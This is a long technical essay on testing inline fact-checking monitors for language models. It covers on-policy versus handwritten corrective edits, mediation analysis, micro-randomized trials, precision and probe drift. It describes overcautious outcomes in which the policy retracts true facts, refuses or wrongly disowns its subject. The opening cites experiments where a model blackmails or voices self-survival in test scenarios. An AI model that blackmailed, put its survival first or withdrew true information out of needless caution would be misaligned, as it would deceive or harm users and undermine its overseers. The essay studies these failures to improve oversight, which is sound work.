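The off-policy sentences usually had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 25% of the handwritten sentences but only 11% of the on-policy ones.

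A language model computes its next token from the text, so identical words in an identical place have the same effect whoever wrote them. Handwritten and on-policy insertions differ in how well they fit the surrounding text. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", followed a plain statement of who held the passcode. In an on-policy example, the model had just speculated that someone else might have the passcode too, and the next sentence was "However, that's speculative." That sentence refers to a particular idea, which the model then dropped.

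Choosing likely words is not enough to produce a good fit. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose insertions while it could see the probability the model assigned to each token. These insertions still had less effect than sentences sampled from the model.

The results for mathematics were more mixed. The models ignored 9% of the handwritten insertions and changed course after 65%, compared with 32% and 55% for the on-policy ones. But the on-policy insertions scored slightly higher on a separate scale for the strength of the immediate effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does. A factual correction such as "the town built it in 1923" is probably closer to the mathematical case, since it makes sense almost anywhere, but nobody has tested this directly.

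Whether to use handwritten edits therefore depends on the aim of the test. To predict what a particular monitor will do, a builder should insert the edits that monitor produces, however awkward they are. RLFR's edits come from the policy's own weights but from a different prompt, in which the policy corrects a "student", so some may be remarks it would never have made in the middle of its own answer. To learn whether self-correction in general improves later text, on-policy edits are better. A builder can sample many continuations from the flagged claim, pick those that begin with a spontaneous correction, cut them off after the correction and continue from there. This may take many samples if the policy rarely corrects itself.

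After a silent replacement, the policy may repeat the deleted claim a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They replace a sentence with a newly sampled continuation, then look anywhere in the new text for the closest match to the original sentence's meaning. If they find one, they sample again from that point, and they count the rounds until the idea no longer returns. The model's statements about its own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds. Plans for blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the outcome more.

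In a test of factual edits, the grader should record how often "1887" reappears after the system has changed it to "1923". Dropping the continuations where it reappears would make replacement look more effective than it is, because those are probably the ones in which the policy most strongly favoured the wrong date.

### Whether the edit acts directly or through the text in between

An edit might improve a claim three paragraphs later directly, because the policy still conditions on the edit, or indirectly, by improving the paragraphs in between. The difference determines whether a system could eventually delete its edits from the context without losing their benefit.

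In causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect by the route it takes, the effect through the first route is the direct effect and the effect through the second is the indirect effect. RLFR uses "direct effect" for the errors that edits themselves repair, so "unmediated" and "mediated" are clearer names here.

Let $Y(e, m)$ be the share of false claims in a later paragraph, where $e$ is 1 if the edit is in the context and 0 if not, and $m$ is the text between the edit and that paragraph. Let $M(1)$ be text that the policy wrote after reading the edit and $M(0)$ be text that it wrote without the edit. Then

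$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{unmediated}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(1,M(0))]}_{\text{mediated}}$$

With a language model, an experimenter can produce $Y(1, M(0))$ by pasting the edit in front of text that the policy wrote without it. Nobody can observe this outcome in medicine, because it would require a patient who takes a drug but whose body responds as if they had not.

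Macar and colleagues used this method to study hints. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added its opening sentences to a prompt without the hint, starting with one and increasing the number one at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each step. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced a series of small choices in the reasoning, and those choices still affected the answer when the hint was no longer in the prompt.

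A factual edit could work the same way. The illustrative figures below show the share of false claims in the second paragraph after an edit.

| | First paragraph written without the edit | First paragraph written after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit absent while the policy writes the second paragraph | 30% | 24% |
| Edit present while the policy writes the second paragraph | 27% | 20% |

The total effect is 10 points, from 30% to 20%. By the formula above, the unmediated part is 3 points (30 to 27) and the mediated part is 7 (27 to 20). Taking the steps in the other order gives 6 points for the mediated part (30 to 24) and 4 for the unmediated part (24 to 20). A report should therefore state the order, as with RLFR's own breakdown. In both orders, most of the benefit comes through the first paragraph. A system that deleted the edit after one paragraph would keep 6 of the 10 points in the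 second paragraph.

Combining an edit with later text that was written without it can produce an incoherent prefix. For example, the edit might give the date as 1923 while the next paragraph describes celebrations in 1887. The policy then has to continue from a contradiction that would rarely arise in normal use. The unmediated effect is easier to interpret for prefixes where the intervening text does not depend on the corrected claim.

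### Randomising every edit

Branching at the first flag measures only the first edit's effect. If edits change the text mainly by accumulating, as the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues allows, the third edit may have a large effect even though the first has almost none. A builder could save the prefix at every flag and branch from each, but the number of continuations would grow quickly.

Health researchers face a similar problem with phone apps that send repeated prompts. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposes randomising at every point where the app could act, instead of assigning each person once to have the app or not. Its example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app has a 40% chance of sending a suggestion, which gives 210 randomisations per person. Researchers mainly measure an outcome soon after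 each randomisation, such as the number of steps in the next hour, but they can also look for delayed effects.

The design needs few participants because it compares each person with and without a suggestion many times. Klasnja and colleagues calculate that 43 people would be enough to detect a small effect of 0.10 standard deviations with 80% power, even if they were available only half the time. Someone who is driving, for example, counts as unavailable, so the app sends no suggestion and the analysis leaves that moment out.

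For an inline monitor, each flag that produces an edit is a decision point. The system randomly inserts the edit or withholds it from the policy, records the choice and the probability it used, and continues. If the policy maintains the claim, there is nothing to insert and the flag does not count. A suitable outcome is the share of false claims among the next ten that the policy writes. The window should have a fixed length. If it ended at the next flag, an edit that prevents errors would delay that flag, and the two groups would have windows of different lengths.

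In this illustrative example, a monitor flags four claims in each of 1,000 answers and inserts each edit with probability one half. Each percentage is the share of the next ten claims that are false.

| Edits already inserted | Number of flags | Edit withheld | Edit inserted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,875 | 29% | 28% | −1 point |
| 1 | 1,375 | 28% | 25% | −3 points |
| 2 | 625 | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
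| 3 | 125 | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

Averaged over all 4,000 flags, an edit reduces the share of false claims by 2.3 points. An inline monitor may still be justified, because the effects accumulate. After four inserted edits, the share is 18% instead of 29%, a fall of 11 points. The average effect of one edit and the difference between whole runs are separate measures, and one can be large when the other is small.

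The average also depends on how often the system inserts edits. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) is a later guide to designing and analysing these trials. Its central quantity is the causal excursion effect, which is the effect of acting rather than not acting at one moment, averaged over what happened earlier under the trial's own schedule. In the example, the system inserts each edit with probability one half, so few answers reach the fourth flag with three edits in place. The last row has only about 63 flags on each side. Even if all the claims were independent, the standard error of its difference would be about 2 points, as large as the difference itself.

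Raising the probability would produce more cases with many earlier edits but fewer with none. A builder can get both by randomly assigning each answer an insertion rate, such as 25%, 50% or 90%, and using that rate at every flag in the answer. Random assignment also allows a fair comparison between rates. Comparing the rows of the table isn't fair, because in real data the answers that reach a later flag with few edits may differ in other ways from those that reach it with many.

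Klasnja and colleagues warn against adjusting the analysis for any factor that the intervention may already have changed. For a monitor, the analysis can safely adjust for the topic of the question or the probe's score at the flag, since both were fixed before the random choice. Adjusting for the length of the rest of the answer or the number of later flags is not safe, because the edit may have altered them.

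A team could run such a trial in a live product without hiding corrections from users, as long as the random choice determines only whether each edit enters the policy's context. When the system withholds an edit from the policy, it can still show the edit to the user as a note beside the text.

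## Checking whether the model has become more accurate or only more cautious

Counting false claims favors answers that say less. An empty answer contains no errors, and an answer that hedges or withdraws most of its facts may contain very few. Because an inline monitor's edits are examples of doubt, a model with those edits in its context could become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

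RLFR's results show how much caution alone could achieve. In silent runs of the original Gemma-3-12B, the monitor caught 10.9 of the 17.5 hallucinations in an average answer and raised about 1.2 false alarms. Deleting every flagged claim, with no training and no other edits, would remove 62% of the hallucinations, or 55% after subtracting the true claims lost, as RLFR's formula does. The full system reached 58%. Deletion would leave gaps in the text, and later sentences might depend on the missing ones. Still, a monitor that edits should give the reader more correct information than deletion would.

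### Measures that expose caution

No single number separates accuracy from caution, because a worse answer can do well on any one of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How a worse answer can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | Count the checkable statements | By adding trivial facts |
| Errors per claim | Divide false claims by all claims | By stating only what is easy |
| Supported claims kept | Find the share of true claims in the silent answer that the inline answer also makes | By adding new errors beside them |
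| Hedging rate | Find the share of claims with a qualifier such as "possibly" | By being confidently wrong |
| Refusal rate | Find the share of answers that decline the question | By avoiding the question without refusing |
| Blind preference | Ask judges to choose between two answers without knowing their source | By sounding better than it is |

The most direct test is to count how many supported claims remain when the monitor edits the answer, but this count needs a baseline. Two answers to the same question differ by chance even when the monitor makes no edits, so a builder should first measure how many supported claims two such answers share.

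The hedging rate is more useful when calculated separately for true and false claims. If the edits raise the rate for false claims but not for true ones, the policy has become better at identifying which of its claims are uncertain. If both rates rise equally, it has only become more cautious.

Measuring hedges requires a labeller that people have checked. Builders could adapt the procedure in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to users' mistakes. The researchers labelled individual phrases as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Native speakers of five languages checked 1,000 lines. They agreed closely with each other and somewhat less closely with the language model that labelled the rest.

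### What RLFR's counts show

The next table uses the results that Prasad and colleagues published for runs with one edit per flag.

| | Original model, silent | Original model, inline | Trained policy, silent | Trained policy, inline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 63.6 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 59.4 |
| False claims per answer | 17.5 | 13.0 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| Errors per claim | 27.6% | 21.2% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
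| Claims not graded false | 46.0 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 49.8 |

Training alone hardly changed the number of claims. Inserting edits reduced it slightly, and sampling 32 edits per flag gave a similar number, 59.1.

To find out how much the smaller number of claims matters, let $C$ be the claims per answer and $r$ the share that are false, with 0 for the original silent run and 1 for the trained inline run. The change in errors is

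$$\Delta E = r_0\,(C_1 - C_0) + C_1\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

The first term, the effect of making fewer claims, is −1.1. The second, the effect of a lower error rate, is −6.7. Fewer claims therefore explain about 14% of the total fall of 7.8 errors. Even if all four missing claims had been false, leaving them out would have lowered the error rate only to 22.6%, not 16.3%.

The main caveat is that the claim count includes the text of the edits, which could make the error rate look too low. For example, an edit that says Babe Ruth won seven World Series, not twelve, may add one or two true claims that the policy did not make in its ordinary text. But with about six edits per answer, this could explain the whole difference between the trained policy's silent and inline runs only if each edit contained more than three claims, all true. That is implausible, since nearly half of the policy's edits failed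 to repair the error.

The last row of the table is less conclusive. Claims not graded false include those that Gemini could not verify (about 12% of claims in the training data) and true claims inside edits. If each edit contributed one true claim, the policy's own total would be about 43, below the original model's 46. The published figures therefore cannot show whether the policy kept more or fewer of its true claims.

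**Vaguer claims.** A claim count also doesn't measure how much information each claim gives. "Marie Curie was born in 1867" and "Marie Curie was born in the 1800s" each count as one true claim. Some of RLFR's successful corrections lose detail in this way. In one, the policy replaced an invented study, "Weinberg et al. (2010)", with a general remark about numerous studies, and Gemini graded the error as fixed. During training, a judge compared the names, dates and numbers in each correction with those in the original claim. A builder could use the same judge to check whether the policy's later text has become vaguer.

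Prasad and colleagues also compared the original and trained models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the original model's answers, the divergence averaged 0.0166 within false claims and 0.0127 within supported ones. This suggests that training changed the probabilities more within false claims, as a builder would want. The evidence is weak, though, because answers varied widely and a model's probabilities may shift more easily wherever it is unsure.

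The trained policy also did about as well as the original on ten standard benchmarks. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. These tests show that it did not lose much general ability, but most have short answers and none included edits. Prasad and colleagues do not report rates of hedging or refusal.

### When the policy disowns its subject

Averages can hide individual answers that the edits have ruined. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the first edit correctly replaced an invented raid on a logging operation with the government's seizure of company records. But after the monitor flagged a later sentence about suspected tax offences, the policy repeatedly said it was not familiar with the case, rather than withdrawing only that detail.

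In other derailed answers, the policy refuses to address the question. Such failures affect only about 3% of inline answers. Prasad and colleagues expect a more capable model and training on answers that already contain edits to solve the problem.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) links a model's retractions to its internal belief about what it has written. If the same link holds here, the false statement that the case was unfamiliar may have weakened the policy's belief in everything else it wrote about the case.

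Derailed answers may lower the average number of claims as well as the number of errors. If 3% of answers lost all their claims, the average would fall by 1.9 claims, nearly half the decline between the trained policy's silent and inline runs. Some of the apparent caution could come from a few derailed answers rather than a small change in all of them. To detect this, a builder can report the share of inline answers that have fewer than half as many supported claims as the matching silent answers.

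A system could also check whether an edit denies the existence of something named in the user's question, and verify any such edit with a web search before inserting it. Blocking all such edits would be a mistake, because users sometimes ask about things that do not exist.

Retractions can also remove true information without derailing the answer. Of 20 randomly chosen edits that Prasad and colleagues published, four were retractions that cast doubt on something true. In one, the policy had given false early names for the Fugees, a hip-hop group, then withdrew both the names and the group's true place of origin. In another, it had cited a real machine-learning paper with the wrong conference and authors, then responded that it did not recognise the algorithm. Because the monitor was right to flag these claims, they do not count as false alarms. RLFR's figure of about one damaged true claim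 per answer covers only false alarms, so it understates the loss.

### More hedging without more right answers

A warning can make a model acknowledge a problem without solving it. Ou (2026) demonstrated this in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* by planting errors directly in the activations of six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ou recorded the activations a model forms as it prepares to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark, then added them to the model's activations while it read a request for a haiku about another topic, such as a cellphone. The text of the request stayed the same.

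When Ou asked the models to quote the request, they gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou then added warnings to the prompt and examined 96 haikus per condition from the four models whose final answers were easiest to score.

| Warning | Planted topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| States the true topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
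| Asks the model to reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| "Something is off" | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

Ou calls a haiku about both topics a hedge. Warnings raised the share of hedges to as much as 13%, but at most 4% of haikus returned to the true topic alone. Warnings that stated the true topic worked no better than vague ones. The models often wrote reasoning that mentioned the conflict but explained it away, for example by suggesting that the user had changed their mind.

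This result does not apply directly to an inline monitor, which usually deals with errors in the text. When Ou put the wrong request in plain text instead of in the activations, the same warning did correct it. Models can also recover from errors planted in their written reasoning, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), which tested models including Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Ou's experiment is more relevant to errors that come from the model's internal state, where a correction in the text may have less effect. For both kinds of error, a test should count hedged answers separately from correct ones.

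### How readers respond to visible corrections

Prasad and colleagues had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers, each with one from the original model and one from the trained policy, considering accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

Both answers came from silent runs, so neither contained visible corrections. The result suggests that training did not harm the policy's ordinary writing, but it does not show whether people like reading answers with six interruptions. The test may also be insensitive, because Gemini's judgments barely favored the trained policy, whose answers contained 10% fewer hallucinations.

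In a better test, people would compare a silent answer, an inline answer, and the inline answer with its corrections merged into clean prose. Comparing the two inline versions would show whether readers dislike the interruptions, and comparing the clean version with the silent answer would show which content they prefer.

The closest user study concerns a single correction in a conversation. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a social chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, each participant received a correction from an expert chatbot, a web page or Drew itself. All three reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but people corrected by Drew rated it 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

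This is a good reason to write edits in the policy's own voice, as RLFR does. But the study had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so it does not show that a corrected error is better for trust than no error. Sen and Lee also did not test repeated corrections, but they cite research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures. Readers might likewise not fully trust an answer that corrects itself six times.

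The wording of a correction also affects what readers believe. *Pushback in a Haystack* reports a study in which 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate 47% of the time after explicit refutation, but only 29% of the time after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that combined affirmation with indirect pushback produced a significant change.

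Most of RLFR's successful repairs are retractions, often such as "I'm not familiar with that specific paper." Gemini can grade a retraction as correct even if the reader still believes the claim. However, the study tested responses to statements users supplied, and people may give up a claim more easily when the chatbot made it.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a small model starts the answer and a larger one continues it. By default, the larger model corrects a bad opening with one sentence that begins "Correction:", but it can also recover more conversationally or with a joke. For factual answers, a short, explicit label seems safest because the reader can see exactly what has changed.

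### Deciding how much caution is worth having

Prasad and colleagues say that inline edits teach the model in context to be more careful with its claims, and they accept some caution as a natural effect. This is reasonable for their prompts, which encourage guessing by asking for as many specific details as possible. Leaving out an invented citation improves an answer, even if nothing replaces it.

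Caution can do harm because doubt also affects true statements. Theron's experiment showed that doubt placed on correct reasoning steps can spoil right answers. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, starting a response with "Wait a minute" made models challenge false statements more often, but sometimes true ones too. Readers also can't easily notice when the policy has left out a fact, though they can at least check a false claim.

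The choice depends on the cost of an error compared with the cost of an omission. Suppose a true claim is worth 1 to the reader, a false claim costs $c$, and a missing claim is worth nothing. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true, its expected value is $p - c(1-p)$, so the policy should include it only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold $c$ is 50%. It may be lower for a list of ideas that someone will check anyway. In a legal brief, one false citation might do as much harm as nine true ones do good, which would make the threshold 90%.

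The same reasoning applies to RLFR's edits. Inserting them into the trained policy's answers reduced the number of false claims by 6.1. The number of other claims lost depends on how many true claims the edits themselves added.

| True claims assumed in each edit | Change in the policy's own claims not graded false | Insertion is worthwhile if $c$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.2 | 0.7 |
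| 2 | −10.6 | 1.7 |

If an error is at least twice as bad as an omission, insertion is worthwhile in all three cases. If errors matter less than omissions, it may not be. This calculation treats unverifiable claims as true and gives every omission the same weight, which will often be wrong. Omitting a drug interaction from medical advice can be as dangerous as stating a false one, while a missing anecdote in a biography hardly matters. A builder should therefore set separate weights for the most important kinds of claim before seeing the results, to avoid choosing a value of $c$ that favours the monitor.

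## Recalibrating the monitor after its edits change the error rate

A builder usually sets a monitor's threshold on text without edits, because no edited text exists until the monitor is running. The edits then make errors rarer, so a monitor whose flags were right nine times in ten may now be right only eight times in ten, even if it still distinguishes true claims from false ones as well as before. Its scores may also become less reliable, because its probe was trained on unedited text and now runs on text full of corrections.

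### Fewer errors, lower precision

Let $b$ be the base rate, $r$ the recall and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims that the monitor flags. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + \alpha(1-b)}$$

The same rule is easier to use in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{r}{\alpha}$$

The ratio $r/\alpha$ measures how well the monitor separates false claims from true ones. If this ratio stays the same while $b$ falls, precision also falls.

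In RLFR's silent runs, 24.9% of the trained policy's claims were false. The monitor flagged 61% of these and about 2.6% of the others, so the ratio of the two rates, $r/\alpha$, was about 23. The next table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 152 | 20 | 88% |
| 16% | 97 | 22 | 81% |
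| 10% | 61 | 24 | 72% |
| 5% | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| 2% | 12 | 26 | 32% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most claims were already correct. Precision falls because the monitor has fewer errors to find.

This matters most for stronger policies. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of about 500 words, 9.5% of the facts lacked support. On such text, a monitor that separated true from false claims as well as RLFR's does would have a precision of about 71%, before any edits reduced the error rate further.

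### What happened to RLFR's monitor

RLFR's results test this arithmetic twice, once with the original Gemma-3-12B and once with the trained policy. The rates below come from Prasad and colleagues' published counts, averaged over three runs. They are approximate, partly because claims that Gemini could not verify count as correct.

| | Original model, silent | Original model, inline | Trained policy, silent | Trained policy, inline |
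|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 27.6% | 21.2% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| Recall | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| False-alarm rate | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Precision expected from the base rate alone | | 0.87 | | 0.82 |
| Actual precision | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The lower base rate explains the whole drop in precision for the original model, but precision fell less than expected for the trained policy. On the trained policy's output, the monitor caught a smaller share of the errors and raised fewer false alarms, as it would have with a higher threshold, though the threshold stayed at 0.7.

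Part of the drop in recall and false-alarm rate may come from a difference in counting, because Gemini counts claims inside the edits and the probes skip them. A false claim inside an edit therefore counts as an error the monitor missed, and a true one counts as a claim it correctly did not flag. Fewer than one false claim per answer inside the edits would explain the lower recall, but the lower false-alarm rate would require about 14 true claims per answer, or more than two per edit, which seems high. The difference in counting also doesn't explain why recall did not fall with the original model, whose edits were much worse than the trained policy's.

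The edits may also change which claims the policy makes. If it stops making low-confidence claims, its remaining errors will be high-confidence ones, which a probe may find harder to detect. Its remaining true claims will also be high-confidence, so fewer of them will set off the monitor.

The probe may give lower scores to the same claims when edits come before them. A builder can test this after an inline run by deleting the edits from the finished answer, passing the text through the policy again and comparing the two scores for each claim. Each claim is worded the same both times, so any difference comes from the context. Claims that refer back to a correction are best left out, since they may make little sense without it.

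### Why a probe's scores can drift

A probe learns a direction in the activations that correlates with false claims, but what that direction represents may change over the course of a text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed how much it can change in Gemma 3 27B.

One study trained a linear classifier to tell factual answers from non-factual ones by a model's activations, using yes/no questions with both possible answers supplied. The study then put a conversation before the questions. In one conversation, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the subject of the conversation, it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model itself answered 78% of the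 chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none correctly after it.

The classifier already had some protection against this. An earlier version failed when the user said it was "opposite day", so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data. The new version worked on opposite day but still failed after the longer conversations. A probe trained on one kind of edited text may likewise fail on another.

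The reversal also happened when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written, so edits from a template or a stronger model could have the same effect as the policy's own. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the size RLFR uses, and almost absent at 4 billion, so a probe that works well on a small policy may drift more on a large one.

These conversations pushed the model into a role, whereas a correction about a baseball player's record does not. Clearly labelled science-fiction stories changed the classifier's verdicts much less. Ordinary edits probably don't cause anything as severe as a reversal. The danger is greater after a mistaken retraction such as "I'm not familiar with this case", because the rest of the answer is about the same case. If the retraction makes the model represent true statements about the case as false, the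 probe will flag them and trigger more retractions. This could contribute to the derailed answers in RLFR, though nobody has checked the probe's scores in them.

The case for RLFR is in some tension with its use of probes. Prasad and colleagues cite Lampinen's paper to support their idea that edits change the model's beliefs, but the probes read the same internal states that the edits would change. If the edits change those states enough to improve the writing, there is less reason to trust a probe trained on unedited answers.

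Other studies disagree about how well probes work on unfamiliar text. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe fitted once and then frozen detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested, even with new vocabulary or more distracting text, and on five of the six with two such changes at once. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies much larger models, reports that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Outperforming the model's own confidence is also weak evidence that a probe works well, since that confidence can be nearly useless.

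Even a modest drift in the text can change how often a monitor fires at a fixed threshold. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a probe whose threshold was set to fire on 10% of tokens. It did so on new text from the same collection, but fired on 3.8% of tokens in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions.

Refitting may be enough to restore the monitor's performance. According to *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predict whether an answer is correct do badly on unfamiliar data, especially long answers, but new linear probes trained on that data can still do well. The activations still contain the information, and only its relation to correctness has changed.

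### How precise a monitor has to be

Whether a fall in precision matters depends on what each flag does. Suppose that inserting an edit after a real error improves the outcome by $B$, and that inserting one after a false alarm worsens it by $H$. If the monitor's precision is $\pi$, the average gain per flag is

$$\pi B - (1-\pi)H$$

This is above zero when

$$\pi > \pi^* = \frac{H}{B+H}$$

The break-even precision $\pi^*$ is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. Theron calculated it for the experiment that inserted low-confidence tags into mathematics solutions.

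| Model | Ordinary instructions | With an instruction to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 44.6% | 20.5% |

With the instruction to recheck, a monitor for Qwen would still help if only 30% of its flags were correct, while a monitor for Mistral would need more than 80% to be correct. This is mainly because Mistral seldom repairs an error even after a correct warning. Phi-4 has the lowest break-even precision, but that estimate is also the least certain. It depends on a harm that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.29$), so the true value could be close to zero or well above 20%.

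These figures measure the benefit against a 95% tag. Measuring it against the model's own tags instead, while keeping Theron's estimate of the harm, raises the break-even precision under ordinary instructions from 56% to 64% for Llama and from 67% to 81% for Mistral, but hardly changes it for the other two models.

The percentages apply only to that experiment, but the formula works for any monitor. For the direct effect in RLFR, $B$ is the share of caught errors that an edit fixes or correctly retracts, and $H$ is the share of false alarms that damage a true claim. In the trained policy's inline runs, $B$ was 56% and $H$ was almost 100%, so the break-even precision is about 64%. The original model's edits damaged true claims less often ($H$ was 62%) but fixed or retracted far fewer of the caught errors ($B$ was 21%), which raised the break-even precision to 75%.

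Both systems were above these levels, at 0.85 and 0.87. But if the trained policy's monitor kept the recall and false-alarm rate of its silent runs, its precision would drop below 64% once fewer than about 7% of claims were false. The edits would then damage more true claims than they repaired false ones. Inserting them could still be worthwhile, but only if they improved the later text.

### Letting the policy overrule the monitor

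A policy that can reject a flag may make up for some of the lost precision, but only if it rejects wrong flags more often than right ones. In inline runs, the original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, depending on the run. The same model maintained 39% of its false claims when Prasad and colleagues collected the training data. The two figures come from different sets of claims, but they suggest that Gemma rejected right and wrong flags about equally often. If so, its rejections reduced the number of edits without making the remaining ones more likely to be right.

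After 60 of the 360 training steps, the policy maintained only 3 to 9% of the wrongly flagged claims in silent runs, and by the end it maintained almost none. Sampling several edits has a similar effect without training. When the original model wrote 32 candidates for each flag, it maintained only 2 to 4% of the wrongly flagged claims, because "maintain" rarely won the vote.

The check works only if the policy maintains true claims more often than false ones. If training taught it to maintain half of the true claims it was asked about and a tenth of the false ones, the ratio $r/\alpha$ would rise by a factor of 1.8. At a base rate of 5%, the precision of the inserted edits would rise from 55% to 68%, but the monitor would lose a tenth of its correct flags.

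### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one claim can be high for a whole answer. If the monitor flags each correct step with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, the chance that $n$ correct steps all pass without a flag is

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

Theron gives the example of a six-step solution whose only error is in the last step. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the five correct steps all pass unflagged 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). In a twenty-step solution whose only error is in the last step, the nineteen correct steps all pass unflagged only 38% of the time.

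Theron counts the other 23% of the six-step solutions as a 23-point loss in accuracy. This is too pessimistic, because many solutions still succeed after a false alarm. The most harmful tag in the experiment lowered Llama's success rate on correct steps by 22.8 points. If one such tag appeared in 23% of solutions, overall accuracy would fall by about 5 points.

Long factual answers have many more chances for a false alarm. In RLFR's inline runs, the monitor wrongly flagged only 1.9% of the trained policy's correct claims, but an average answer contained about 50 of them. If false alarms were independent, about six answers in ten would contain at least one, and keeping nine in ten free of them would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. The real share of answers with a false alarm is probably lower than six in ten because false alarms tend to cluster, as when one invented illustration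 sets off several flags.

Edits near the start of an answer can affect the most text. Raising the threshold there would prevent some damaging false alarms but also some correct edits, so a builder should test a threshold that varies with position before adopting it.

### Why logs from inline runs mislead

Refitting the monitor to recent logs is the obvious way to recalibrate it, but the monitor's edits helped produce those logs. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

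In medicine, successful predictions often prevent the outcome they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and medication, and the patient's blood pressure stays up, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reproduces this effect in a simulation, where the measured accuracy of an unchanged model falls as doctors act on more of its warnings and their treatments become more effective. A drop in measured accuracy can even be a sign that a model is helping, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

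An inline monitor differs from the blood-pressure model because it judges a claim that the policy has already written, so the edit cannot change whether that claim was false. But if a grader sees only the edited text in the log, the grader would find the corrected "1923", mark it as true and count a correct flag as a false alarm. Graders must therefore label each claim as it stood before the edit.

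The edits do change the later claims. Suppose a team sees in its inline logs that only 16% of claims are false and decides that the policy no longer needs such an active monitor. It raises the threshold, the monitor inserts fewer edits, and the errors return. In an extreme case, the team might stop inserting edits whenever the logged error rate fell below 20% and resume whenever it rose above that. With RLFR's trained policy, the rate would alternate between about 16% and 25%.

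*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves that repeatedly refitting a risk score in this way can lead to such an alternation when the outcome responds too strongly to a change in the score. With a weaker response, the scores settle, but possibly at a bad level. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Refitting may settle on a score of 30%, which leads to partial treatment and a real risk of 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient would have been better off with full treatment.

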